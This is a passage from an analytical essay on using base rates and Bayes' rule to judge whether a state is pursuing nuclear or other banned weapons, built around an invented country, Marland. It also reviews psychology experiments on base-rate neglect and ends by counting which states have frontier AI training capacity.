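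The timing also casts some doubt on the effect of the other treaties, since new nuclear programmes and active biological ones both peaked after the treaties against them had opened for signature. The chemical ban more plausibly led states to give up weapons they already had. In the newer dataset, between ten and 14 states possessed chemical weapons in 1989, and only five were still pursuing or holding them in 2010. Four of them (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and Syria) were outside the convention at the time, and the fifth, Russia, was destroying its declared stock. According to Poor Toulabi, the convention reached near-universal membership within ten years and was an important driver of the decline. The end of the Cold War probably also helped, since the two largest owners no longer had the same reason to keep their stocks.

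Cost only partly explains why states pursue some weapons more often than others. It fits the record on nuclear weapons, which need expensive plants, and cyber units, which need little more than people and computers. But few governments sought chemical weapons, even though many could have afforded them.

Stigma and military usefulness fit the chemical record better, though their effects are hard to separate. Most governments regarded gas as shameful long before they banned its possession. Gas also has limited value on the battlefield, because wind can disperse it and masks protect trained troops. Drones, by contrast, let an army watch and strike an enemy every day without risking a pilot, and owning them carries no comparable shame. Because governments give up little by forgoing a weapon with little military value, the low uptake of chemical weapons does not show how far stigma would restrain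 governments that badly wanted a stigmatized weapon.

Concealment affects the counts of weapons programmes as well as states' decisions to pursue them. The figures for legal weapons are fairly complete because states parade their drones and announce their cyber commands, partly to impress rivals. The figures for banned weapons are minimums because states hide those programmes. Hidden programmes are unlikely to account for the whole gap between the two. To match the number of states with armed drones in 2019, another 16 states would need to have had undetected chemical programmes in 2010, more than three times the number recorded.

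The weapons that governments agree to ban may also be the ones they found easiest to give up. The United States gave up biological weapons, and Sweden its nuclear effort, before joining the relevant treaties. If this is common, banned weapons would have lower uptake than legal ones even if the bans had no effect. However, the absence of a ban does not prove that governments badly want a weapon. For example, to verify a ban on cyber weapons, inspectors would need access to computers and networks that states also use for legitimate defence and intelligence work. Few governments would allow that, even if they wanted the weapons banned.

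## What a base rate does to an inference of intent

An analyst could judge from the same suspicious building that a weapons programme is unlikely or very likely, depending on the base rate they start from. Marland, an invented country, belongs to the NPT, has a research reactor, and runs a small enrichment plant under inspection. New satellite images show another building, which Marland never declared, with a heavy power supply and a military guard. The government says it is a warehouse.

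### One building, four priors

Suppose analysts judge that 60% of countries with a nuclear weapons programme would have a building like this, and that 10% of countries without one would too, perhaps for other secret military work. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. An analyst who put the chance of a programme at 25% before seeing the images has prior odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

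The table repeats the calculation for other priors. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio needed to raise the probability to 90% (odds of 9 to 1).

| Prior | Reference class | Probability after seeing the building | Ratio needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | NPT members without nuclear weapons | 24% | 171 |
| 25% | States that have built a research reactor | 67% | 27 |
| 50% | None | 86% | 9 |
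| 55% | States that have run an enrichment or reprocessing (ENR) plant | 88% | 7.4 |

All these figures are illustrative. The 5% is the share of NPT members that have sought a bomb since joining, including doubtful cases. The 25% and 55% come from dividing the 17 weapons programmes in the longer version of Bleek's count by the 69 research-reactor states and the 31 ENR states, assuming all 17 belong to both groups. Using the lower count of 16 changes the results only slightly, to 64% and 86%.

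These shares count states that sought a weapon at any time, not those seeking one now. Among capable states without a bomb, the share seeking one at a given moment was 32% up to 2002, 16% from 1991 to 2002, and 11% in 2012 if Iran's programme was still active. If we start from those shares and use the same building as evidence, the probability that a state is seeking a weapon rises to 74%, 53% and 43%, respectively.

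Such a building could raise the probability of a weapons programme from 5% to 90% only if it were at least 171 times as common among countries with a programme as among those without one. The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick observed in *A Theorem for Prediction* that evidence seldom settles a question and usually only makes one hypothesis more or less likely. Analysts can instead combine weaker evidence. Two independent pieces of evidence, each six times as likely to appear if a country has a programme as if it doesn't, would raise 5% to 65%, and three would raise it to 92%.

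### How neglecting the rate inflates intent

An analyst can ignore the base rate without noticing by treating "could" as "does". "Marland could build a bomb within a year" becomes "Marland is a year away from a bomb", which suggests that Marland is already pursuing one. Treating capability as literal proof of intent means starting with a 100% probability of intent, which no reassuring evidence can lower. The error matters more now that, as RSIS reports, countries are considering enrichment plants to protect their fuel supply.

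An analyst who starts at 50% for want of a better number also ignores the base rate. With even prior odds, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, so the 86% in the table is only the ratio of 6 written as a probability and contains no information about how common weapons programmes are. Even odds are also arbitrary, because they depend on how the analyst divides the possibilities. Instead of a weapons programme or none, the analyst could just as well list a weapons programme, a secret civilian plant and an ordinary military store. Giving each a third would make the posterior 75%, although nothing about Marland has changed.

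Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* recommends assuming even odds when judging evidence that may influence a government's decision instead of resulting from it. In 1962, for example, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. The warning was meant to deter the Soviet leaders, so it could have lowered the odds that missiles were coming. An analyst applying the theorem mechanically might raise the odds instead, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give such a warning if missiles were coming. Zlotnick suggests asking what the odds would be after the warning if they had been even before it. The answer is the likelihood ratio, which the analyst then multiplies by the actual prior odds, a step left out by anyone who starts at 50% and stops there.

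Suppose that ten of 200 countries are seeking a bomb, which gives a prior of 5%. Six of those ten have a building like Marland's, and so do 19 of the other 190. Satellites would find 25 suspicious buildings, and false alarms would outnumber true ones by about three to one. An analyst who had started with a prior of 50% would expect about 21 of the 25 countries to be seeking a bomb.

In the same counts, the share of countries with a weapons programme that have the building (six of ten) is often confused with the share of countries with the building that have a weapons programme (six of 25). A similar confusion can make a real sign of risk look harmless. According to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), a news report on Miller's research, only five of the more than 15 countries that have pursued weapons since the first power reactor opened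 had nuclear energy programmes beforehand. But few countries had such programmes, and on Miller's figures, having or building a power reactor is weak evidence *for* a weapons programme, with a likelihood ratio of about 2, though those figures include few weapons programme starts.

### Suspected states are not typical

The reason Marland came to the analysts' attention may justify a prior higher than its group's base rate. Robert Jervis argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* that American analysts were wrong about Iraq in 2003 mainly because its earlier behaviour made unconventional weapons the most sensible assumption. Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme and misled inspectors in the 1980s, so the average rate for capable states would have been too low for it. A high prior was defensible even though the conclusion was wrong. But that prior already took account of Iraq's record, so using the record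 again to interpret an ambiguous purchase as a weapons purchase would have counted the same evidence twice.

Suspicion may also come from watching a country closely. Suppose each harmless site has a 1% chance of looking like a weapons plant from space. If analysts examine ten sites in a country with no programme, they have about a 10% chance of finding at least one that looks suspicious. If they examine 50, the chance is 39%. The likelihood ratio for finding at least one suspicious site among 50 therefore could not exceed about 2.5, even if every real programme left a visible sign. An analyst who receives one alarming photograph needs to know how many sites were examined to find it.

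Secrecy also affects which states face suspicion. *Atomic Ambiguity* finds that the United States made more cooperative overtures to states that openly acknowledged laboratory-scale ENR plants, but fewer to states that made a concerted effort to hide laboratory or pilot plants. The study measures diplomacy, so it doesn't establish what intelligence analysts believed. But if secrecy also leads analysts to suspect a state, a prior based on the states they suspect already accounts for secrecy.

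A better prior for a suspected state might be the share of earlier suspicions that proved correct. A rough calculation from Miller's scoring of American intelligence estimates shows that when analysts predicted a country would proliferate, they were right in 14 of 32 judgements (44%) in 1957–58 and 43 of 51 (84%) in 1960–66. This share already reflects how states come under suspicion, but it nearly doubled within a few years, so it depends heavily on who is doing the suspecting. It also reflects all the evidence those analysts had, so someone who adopts it as a prior for Marland should not multiply it by a likelihood ratio for the building that caused the suspicion.

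### Counting capability once

An analyst who takes the prior from ENR states has already counted Marland's enrichment plant, and counting it again can raise the estimate a lot. All 19 states that Singh and Way list as having sought a nuclear weapon ran an ENR plant at some time, as did 13 of the other 173 states (7.5%), so having run one has a likelihood ratio of about 13. If the analyst starts from 59%, the share of ENR states that sought a weapon, and then multiplies the odds by 13 because Marland has a plant, the estimate rises to 95% with no new evidence.

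Double counting is harder to notice when the new evidence results partly from a capability the prior already reflects. Any country that enriches uranium needs engineers, specialised parts and a large electricity supply. If the prior comes from ENR states, the likelihood ratio must also compare ENR states with one another. Perhaps 10% of all countries without a weapons programme have a building like Marland's, but 20% of such countries with an enrichment industry do. The ratio is then 3 instead of 6, and a prior of 55% rises to 79% instead of 88%.

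Pieces of evidence can overlap in the same way. Zlotnick gives the example of a large power that threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then, analysts already believe it is either about to invade or applying all the pressure it can short of invasion. The troop movements fit both explanations about equally well, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1, however alarming they look.

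Suppose that, after finding the building, analysts learn that Marland has been buying centrifuge parts through front companies. A country building a secret civilian plant because it feared losing its fuel supply would probably hide its purchases too. If that was already the most plausible innocent explanation for the building, the purchases add little evidence of a weapons program. The building raised the analysts' estimate from 5% to about 24%, and it should stay near there. Treating the purchases as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 would raise it to 65%.

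### When a low prior hides a real programme

In the summer of 1962, Cuban refugees told American officials that they had seen objects resembling medium-range missiles near Havana. Zlotnick uses their reports to show that an analyst's opinion of a hypothesis can affect how they weigh the evidence for it. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything as foolish as putting missiles in Cuba had a reason to doubt the refugees. Photographs later confirmed that the missiles were there.

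An analyst can reasonably discount an unreliable source. Suppose a defector says that Marland's building is a weapons plant, and his record suggests a 30% chance that he would say so whether or not it was true. If his account is otherwise as informative as the photographs, its likelihood ratio is about 2 instead of 6, and it raises a 5% prior only to 9%. But if the analyst distrusts him only because a weapons programme seems improbable, the discount is a mistake, because the 5% prior already accounts for that improbability. Counting it twice would lower the posterior from 24% to 9%.

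Priors also go out of date. Zlotnick notes that evidence about a government's policy loses value over time, because governments reconsider their decisions. A clean inspection of Marland ten years ago is some evidence that it had no programme then, but little evidence of what it decided last year.

Even a correct posterior of 24% would be a poor reason to do nothing. Six of the 25 imaginary countries with suspicious buildings are seeking a bomb, and a government that dismissed every case as probably harmless would miss all six. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) use the term "consequence neglect" for giving too little weight to the harm an unlikely event would do. The opposite mistake, "probability neglect", is to focus on the harm and ignore the likelihood.

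An analyst can estimate likelihood and harm separately, then use both to choose a response. Suppose an inspection does one unit of harm and would prevent ten if Marland had a programme. It is worthwhile whenever the probability of a programme exceeds 10%. A war that does five units of harm to prevent the same ten is worthwhile only above 50%. At 24%, only the inspection is justified. An analyst who started from a prior of 50% and reached 86% would think both were justified.

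The Iraq war shows how this calculation can change without any change in the evidence. According to the political science blog Duck of Minerva, American leaders became more sensitive to a low probability of an Iraqi bomb after the attacks of September 2001 because they worried more about the consequences, particularly that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists. Greater potential harm can justify acting on a smaller chance, but it does not make a weapons programme more likely.

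### The reference class problem

Marland is an NPT member, a research-reactor state and an ENR state. It may also be a military dictatorship with a hostile neighbour. Each of these groups has its own base rate, and nothing about Marland determines which one is the true probability that it wants a bomb. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Hans Reichenbach's answer was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That rules out the 5% rate for all NPT members, which is too low for Marland because most members could not enrich uranium if they tried. Among members that have run an ENR plant, between 21% and 33% sought a bomb after joining, which would give posteriors of 61% to 75%. But narrowing the class further soon makes its statistics unreliable. The class of ENR states in the NPT with a military government, a hostile neighbour and an undeclared building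 may contain only one or two states, in which case its rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Analysts can use Akaike's information criterion to decide when to stop dividing states into smaller groups. Under this criterion, an extra rate is worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the rates fit the data, by more than one. On Singh and Way's list, giving ENR states a separate rate from all other states raises it by about 40. Dividing the ENR states again, into those with only laboratories (five of ten sought a weapon) and those with larger plants (14 of 22), raises it by only about 0.3. The data therefore justify the first division but not the second, though the true rates for the two ENR groups may still differ.

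The test cannot help an analyst choose between reference classes that nobody has counted, and it does not correct mistakes in the lists. An analyst who refuses to choose a class because the choice seems too arbitrary still needs a starting probability, and a rate from an imperfect class is easier to defend than a guess or an unexamined 50%.

### Reporting a range

A more practical response is to report the posterior for several reasonable priors. For Marland, the rates at which capable states have been seeking a bomb at a given moment run from 11% to 32%. With a likelihood ratio of 6, the posterior runs from 43% to 74%. The ratio is a judgement, and if it could be anywhere from 3 to 12, the posterior could be anywhere from 27% to 85%. This wide range accurately reflects how little the photographs establish.

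Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that intelligence analysts should assess uncertainty instead of trying to eliminate it, and they show that a common way of judging analysts discourages this. Suppose an analyst thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening. If she earns one point for a correct prediction, she can expect 0.6 points by predicting the event. If she instead states both probabilities and earns the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. She therefore does better by sounding certain. The Brier score, on which lower is better, removes this incentive, because she can expect 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.40 if she claims the event is certain.

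Layout can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how the 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraq opened with 42 paragraphs supporting the judgement that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Doubts about the nuclear case appeared in a two-paragraph box at the end of that section. Readers could hardly miss the doubts or how much less emphasis they received.

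When analysts give a range, officials may pick whichever end suits them. Analysts can limit this by also giving a central estimate and stating the assumptions behind each end. An official who prefers 85% for Marland then has to defend a prior of 32%, based on data that include the Cold War, and a likelihood ratio of 12.

### Governments that know the rate

Base rates describe what governments did in the past, but a government that knows how analysts use them can change its behaviour. *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* examines a similar problem at airports. Profiling lets inspectors concentrate on the passengers with an incentive to attack, but critics say attackers can defeat it by changing their attributes and behaviour.

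Suppose five of 100 countries with open, inspected fuel industries are seeking a bomb. Ten other governments that want a bomb notice that analysts trust this group, and they set up similar industries as cover. Now 15 of the group's 110 members are seeking a bomb. A suspicious building in one of these countries now means a 49% chance of a weapons programme, but an analyst relying on the old rate would still estimate 24%.

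A government can join a treaty or build a power station to disguise its pursuit of a bomb, but it still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and opening its plants to inspectors makes secret work there harder. The traits that are easiest to imitate are therefore the least safe to use in a reference class.

Governments may also pretend to be more dangerous than they are. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* models a small country that can refuse arms inspections to keep a large country guessing. In the model, this ambiguity is a substitute for real weapons, so a country that refuses inspections has less reason to build them, although ambiguity does not always protect it from attack. Refusal is then weak evidence of a weapons programme. If 80% of countries with programmes refuse inspections and 60% of those without them do too, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3, and a refusal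 raises the probability of a programme from 25% to 31%.

Analysts who rely on a low base rate could also raise it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes part of the restraint among countries with nuclear energy to outside pressure, so inspectors who relaxed because of that restraint would weaken the pressure. Choosing some inspections at random, even in countries thought unlikely to pursue weapons, would make it harder for any government to rely on the good record of similar countries.

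## Experiments on how people use base rates

People often give a base rate too little weight when they also have a description or a test result. The size of this error depends on how the problem is worded, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how general it is. Most of the evidence comes from students and doctors, with much less from intelligence analysts.

### Engineers and lawyers

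In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave five short personality sketches to 171 paid volunteers recruited through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon. The volunteers were told that the sketches had been drawn at random from 100 that psychologists had written about successful professionals. One group of 85 was told that the 100 professionals were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other 86 volunteers were told that they were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then estimated how likely each man was to be an engineer. One sketch described Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

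Nobody knows exactly how strongly a taste for puzzles points to engineering, but the design makes this unnecessary. Whatever likelihood ratio R a sketch has, it is the same for both groups and cancels out when their odds are compared:

(70/30 × R) ÷ (30/70 × R) = 5.44

The second group's odds should therefore have been 5.44 times the first group's for every sketch. If the first group thought a man was 50% likely to be an engineer, the second should have said about 84%. Across the five sketches, the first group's answers actually averaged 50% and the second group's averaged 55%.

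When the volunteers had no sketch, they used the base rate correctly and answered 30% or 70%. Kahneman and Tversky wrote one of the five sketches to reveal nothing about the man's job. It described Dick, an able, motivated man of 30 whose colleagues liked him. Volunteers who read it should still have answered 30% or 70%, but they disregarded the base rate, and the median answer in both groups was 50%.

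The instructions may have encouraged this. They said that a panel of experts had judged the same sketches very accurately and that answers close to the panel's would earn a bonus. A volunteer who believed that the sketches revealed the answer had some reason to rely on them, but that belief is a poor reason to answer 50% for Dick.

Another of their experiments suggests that people can distrust evidence and still follow it. Kahneman and Tversky gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of a student called Tom W., describing him as orderly, unsociable and fond of corny puns, and asked which subject he was likely to be studying. More than 95% thought computer science was more likely than humanities or education, although a separate group had guessed that about three times as many graduate students were in humanities or education as in computer science. The sketch came from a type of personality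 test, and the psychology students expected such tests to identify the right subject only 23% of the time.

In a follow-up with different sketches, some participants heard that such predictions were right 55% of the time and others that they were right 27% of the time. Those who heard the lower figure were less confident, but their rankings of the subjects were no closer to the base rates. An analyst who reacted the same way to a doubtful defector would express less confidence in the defector's claim but would not move the estimate back towards the rate for similar states.

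### The medical test

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked physicians, junior hospital doctors and medical students how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015), a review of such problems, reports that 18% gave the correct answer of 2% and 45% said 95%.

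If 1,000 people are tested, the one who is ill tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 who are healthy, so only one in 51 positive results is correct, or about 2%. This assumes that the test never misses a case, which was not stated in the question. If the test did miss some cases, the correct figure would be even lower, so the omission does not justify an answer of 95%.

Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues posed the problem again 36 years later in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014). Of the 61 doctors, hospital staff and students they asked, 14 (23%) answered correctly, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. With so few people, the difference from the earlier 18% could easily be due to chance.

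People who answer 95% may be confusing the chance of the evidence given the hypothesis with the chance of the hypothesis given the evidence, rather than completely neglecting the base rate. David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, argues that many people make this mistake. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) cites an experiment by Mandel and Gaëlle Villejoubert in which both hypotheses were always equally common, so neglecting the base rate could not cause errors. Most participants still got the probabilities wrong, and their errors followed the pattern that this confusion would produce. If Mandel is right, reminding analysts of the base rate will correct only some of their mistakes.

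### Counts instead of percentages

People do much better on the same problem when the numbers are given as counts instead of percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, tested 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each worked through 15 problems twice, a week apart, once with percentages and once with counts. In the percentage version of a problem about breast cancer screening, 1% of women have cancer, 80% of those test positive, and so do 9.6% of the others. In the count version, ten of every 1,000 women have cancer, eight of the ten test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. Eight of the 103 women who test positive therefore have cancer, or just under 8%.

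Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the student's written work showed a valid method. They also varied how much of the calculation students had to do. The "full" version gave the base rate and the two test rates separately, while the "short" version combined some of them.

| Version of the problem | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts |
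|---|---|---|
| Full | 16% | 46% |
| Short | 28% | 50% |

Their records of the students' methods also show how often students went wrong by neglecting the base rate. In the full percentage version, about 30% of answers relied on the test rates and made little or no use of the base rate, compared with 13% when the problem used counts. The most common identifiable mistake over the whole experiment was equivalent to answering the screening problem with 0.8%, the share of all women who both have cancer and test positive, instead of the share of women with positive tests who have cancer. About three-quarters of these answers came from the short version, which supplied that figure; in the full version, students had to calculate it. This mistake makes the answer too low. An analyst who made it about Marland, the invented country with an undeclared building, would multiply 5% by 60% and put the chance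 of a weapons programme at 3% instead of 24%.

Counts help doctors too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of doctors' answers to four diagnostic problems were correct when the problems used counts.

Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage credited simpler arithmetic and suggested that the mind evolved to learn from events it could count. Others think counts help by showing which group is part of which, so a reader can see the eight women among the 103. Johnson and Tubau find common ground between these views in the evidence that counts help only when they keep this structure. Restating a probability of 1% as "1% of women" does not keep it. In a smaller experiment with 15 students, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found 60 correct solutions when problems gave percentages of a group and 66 when they gave probabilities for a single case.

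Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the medical-test problem in counts, and 72% of their participants solved it, compared with 18% in 1978. Some of the gain may come from a clearer question, because their version also stated that the test never missed a case and explained that a lottery had picked the people tested. In the Salzburg experiment, about half the answers were wrong even with counts.

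### How general the error is

Jonathan Koehler reviewed the experiments in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996) and argued that psychologists had overstated the fallacy. He concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree. They use them more when they have learned them through experience, when the problem is stated in counts, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual case.

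Experiments on the engineer problem have produced conflicting results. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, suspected that participants did not think of the sketches as randomly drawn. When participants drew the sketches themselves, their answers came closer to Bayes' rule than to a judgement based only on resemblance. Participants who are told that a sketch was drawn at random may reasonably doubt it, since experimenters usually choose their examples. The same doubt is sensible in intelligence work, where a suspicious photograph rarely reaches an analyst at random.

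Researchers disagree partly about what standard to compare people with. The gap of five percentage points between Kahneman and Tversky's two groups was statistically significant, so the volunteers did use the base rate, as Koehler says. But the gap was far smaller than Bayes' rule requires, as Brian Gibbs noted in a reply that called Koehler's message "right in substance but wrong in tone". How impressive the result seems depends on whether the reader expected people to ignore base rates or to follow Bayes' rule. Koehler (1997), in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research*, accepted that this expectation changes the message, but thought researchers should stop testing whether people follow Bayes' rule exactly. For an analyst, the size of the shortfall matters more than whether it counts as neglect, and in the engineer problem it was large.

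Koehler's other objection applies more directly to weapons pursuit. He wrote that real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, so a researcher cannot call someone's judgment wrong merely because it differs from a calculation that uses one. The share of states that have sought a nuclear weapon fits this description well because it depends heavily on which states and years are counted. An analyst may be sensible to give such a rate less weight than a base rate given in a laboratory experiment.

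Several psychologists who replied to Koehler accepted much of his criticism but wanted to keep the experiments. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996) defends both laboratory research and Bayes' rule as a standard. *How are base rates used* (1996) agrees that people use base rates in the laboratory and in everyday life, but argues that only controlled experiments can establish how they do it and how groups differ. *Nuancing should not imply neglecting* (1996) warns against assuming that the original findings have been explained away.

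Clark McCauley argued that under Bayes' rule, a base rate differs from evidence about an individual only in coming first, which calls into question the distinction on which the debate rests. For example, a state's enrichment plant can be used to set the base rate or treated as evidence about that state. Working analysts have to decide which fact is the base rate, a choice the researcher makes in advance in an experiment, so what looks like neglect of the base rate may sometimes be a different way of dividing up the same information.

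Koehler's conditions still give some reason to expect weapons analysts to neglect the base rate of weapons pursuit. New programmes are too rare for analysts to learn the rate from experience, while the evidence about a particular state is usually detailed and vivid.

### Training intelligence analysts

Mandel tested whether a short tutorial could improve probability judgements among 43 trainee analysts at the Canadian Forces School of Military Intelligence. They solved eight problems before the tutorial and eight of matching difficulty after it. The tutorial taught them to turn percentages into counts and draw them as a branching tree. For most trainees, the examples concerned whether a person was an insurgent.

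In each test problem, a stranger belonged to either group A or group B, and the trainees gave a probability for each. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B smoke, and the stranger smokes. If the groups are equally large, the chance that he belongs to A is 80 divided by 120, or 67%, and the chance for B is 33%. The two answers should add up to 100%. A trainee who confused the chance that a member of a group smokes with the chance that a smoker belongs to that group might say 80% and 40%, which add up to 120%.

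| Measure | Before the tutorial | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum of the two probabilities | 91% | 99% |
| Trainees whose answers added up in all eight problems | 54% | 83% |
| Trainees who always chose the group they had rated more likely | 53% | 83% |

The last two rows leave out three trainees who answered 50% to most of the early problems, probably because they did not know what else to say. More experienced trainees did no better than beginners, so trainees did not seem to learn this skill on the job.

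The improvement is encouraging, but Mandel had no comparison group that solved both sets of problems without the tutorial, so some of it may come from practice. He also tested the trainees immediately afterwards, which couldn't show whether the improvement lasted. Earlier experiments by Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, with other participants, suggest that such lessons can last. People who had learned to draw counts did as well five weeks or three months later as they had right after the lesson, while people who had learned the formula forgot much of it.

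A more serious limitation for weapons analysis is that the two groups were always the same size, so someone who ignored the base rate would get the same answer as someone who used it. Mandel's experiment shows that trainees became more consistent, but not that they would lower an estimate when weapons programmes were rare.

### Structured techniques and forecasting

Intelligence agencies have relied more on checklists and structured methods than on training in probability. Mandel writes that few of these methods have been tested scientifically and that most reflect what seemed sensible to their inventors. In one popular method, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), analysts list the possible explanations, mark which evidence is inconsistent with each, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

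ACH can go wrong when one explanation is much more common than the others. Dhami and colleagues (2019) point out that its results then depart from Bayes' rule, and that one explanation was much more common in their own experiment with the method. Marland's building is consistent with both a weapons plant and an ordinary military store. Counting inconsistencies would rate the two explanations equally, even if stores are far more common. Analysts could enter the base rate as another item of evidence, but they would have to weigh it, because a mark of "consistent" or "inconsistent" doesn't show whether the rate is 5% or 40%. Dhami and colleagues find the method's popularity surprising because little research has tested it. An American government manual from 2009 and a British defence handbook from 2013 both include it.

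Analysts do better in studies of real forecasts than on the laboratory problems. Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 2014 that strategic intelligence analysts distinguished well between events that would happen and events that would not. Their probabilities were also fairly accurate, and when they erred they tended to be too cautious. Friedman, by contrast, found more recently that security officials were overconfident. Both findings may be correct, since analysts who must defend a forecast to policymakers have more reason to avoid strong claims than officials answering a researcher's questions. Neither finding establishes how well people use base rates. A forecaster can reach a sensible probability from knowledge of a country without considering how common the event is, as American proliferation analysts may have done by the 1960s.

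Feedback may also help forecasters more than it can help weapons analysts. The US intelligence community has run a prediction market in which analysts forecast events and later learn clearly whether they were right, so they can correct overconfidence or excessive caution. Participants are a small, self-selected group who may already be better at forecasting. A judgement about weapons intent, however, may go unchecked for decades. Singh and Way added Egypt's pursuit of a bomb to their list only after 2004, thirty years after it had ended.

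### From a given rate to a chosen one

In the engineer problem and the medical-test problem, the researcher gives participants the base rate. A weapons analyst must choose one, and different reasonable choices can move the estimate for Marland from 24% to 88% even when the arithmetic is correct. Most of these problems also give the likelihood ratio, whereas an analyst has to judge how often a peaceful state would put up a guarded building. A lesson in drawing trees would help an analyst combine the base rate and the likelihood ratio, but it would not help the analyst find either number.

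None of the experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, Casscells, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, or Mandel asked participants to judge whether a state wanted a weapon. Mandel's tutorial about insurgents comes closest, but it concerned individuals. The experiments therefore provide evidence only by analogy that weapons analysts neglect base rates. Researchers could adapt the engineer problem to test this directly. Two groups of analysts would receive the same file on an invented state, but one group would be told that 5% of similar states had sought a bomb and the other that 40% had. If both groups gave nearly the same estimate, they would be neglecting the rate. A third group could receive the file with no rate and a list of possible reference classes, to test how analysts choose among them, which the laboratory problems leave out.

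## Base rates for states with frontier AI capacity

Only the United States and China clearly have frontier AI capacity, meaning the computing power, staff and organisations needed to train AI models near the current best. Armed forces in both countries use or are adopting advanced models. There is little public evidence that either government runs a project to gain a decisive lead over its rivals through AI, and no binding international agreement bans such a project. The nuclear base rate draws on several decades of history and 32 states with an enrichment or reprocessing (ENR) plant. A comparable rate for AI would have to be estimated from two states and a few years of data, without an agreed definition of pursuit.

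### How many states qualify

Researchers often measure frontier capacity by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP. Of these, 26 have American developers, four Chinese, two French and one Saudi. Britain could count as a fifth country, because Google DeepMind, which worked on several of the American models, has its headquarters in London. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both American, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

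Many more states qualify at lower thresholds. Training a model above 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which many companies and some universities can afford. Epoch AI attributes over half of the known models at that scale to the United States, a quarter to China, 45 to the European Union and 42 to Britain. Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's data, also lists Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

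Counting the countries that have AI hardware gives a still larger group. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on an Oxford study that found AI chips in public cloud data centres in 33 countries, 24 of which had the infrastructure to train models. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a similar method, based on the data centre regions of nine large cloud companies. Such counts miss computers that a company or government builds for its own use, and they count a country with one modest site the same as a country with dozens.

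| Threshold | Qualifying states |
|---|---|
| Hosts AI chips in a public cloud | 33 |
| Hosts public cloud infrastructure for training | 24 |
| Developed a model above 10^23 FLOP | at least 11 |
| Developed a model above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 | 4, or 5 with Britain |
| Home to nearly all the top-ranked models in mid-2026 | 2 |
| Developed a model with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025 | 1 |

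The row for mid-2026 comes from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. According to the index, only a handful of countries have the computing power, data, talent and money to develop competitive frontier models.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, it grows about 74-fold in three years. A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known training run, stays current but can leave a country's status uncertain. Grok-3 was the largest model in Epoch's list at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and every model with an estimate of at least a tenth of that came from an American company. The largest Chinese model, GLM-4-Plus,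 reached about a thirteenth. Epoch inferred its compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so China could fall on either side of the threshold.

The next group of states is still far from the frontier. In South Korea, for example, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained a model called A.X K1 from scratch, using up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. According to CNAS, the model has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on about ten trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the 10^25 threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok-3. Still, CNAS counted 21 government-backed models below the frontier that developers were training from scratch in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

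The hardware may spread too. A 2025 Epoch AI table lists sites planned for completion between 2027 and about 2031 in France, India, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the UAE, each with the computing power of more than a million Nvidia H100 chips. Some may never open, and frontier AI will have advanced by then.

### Who controls the computers

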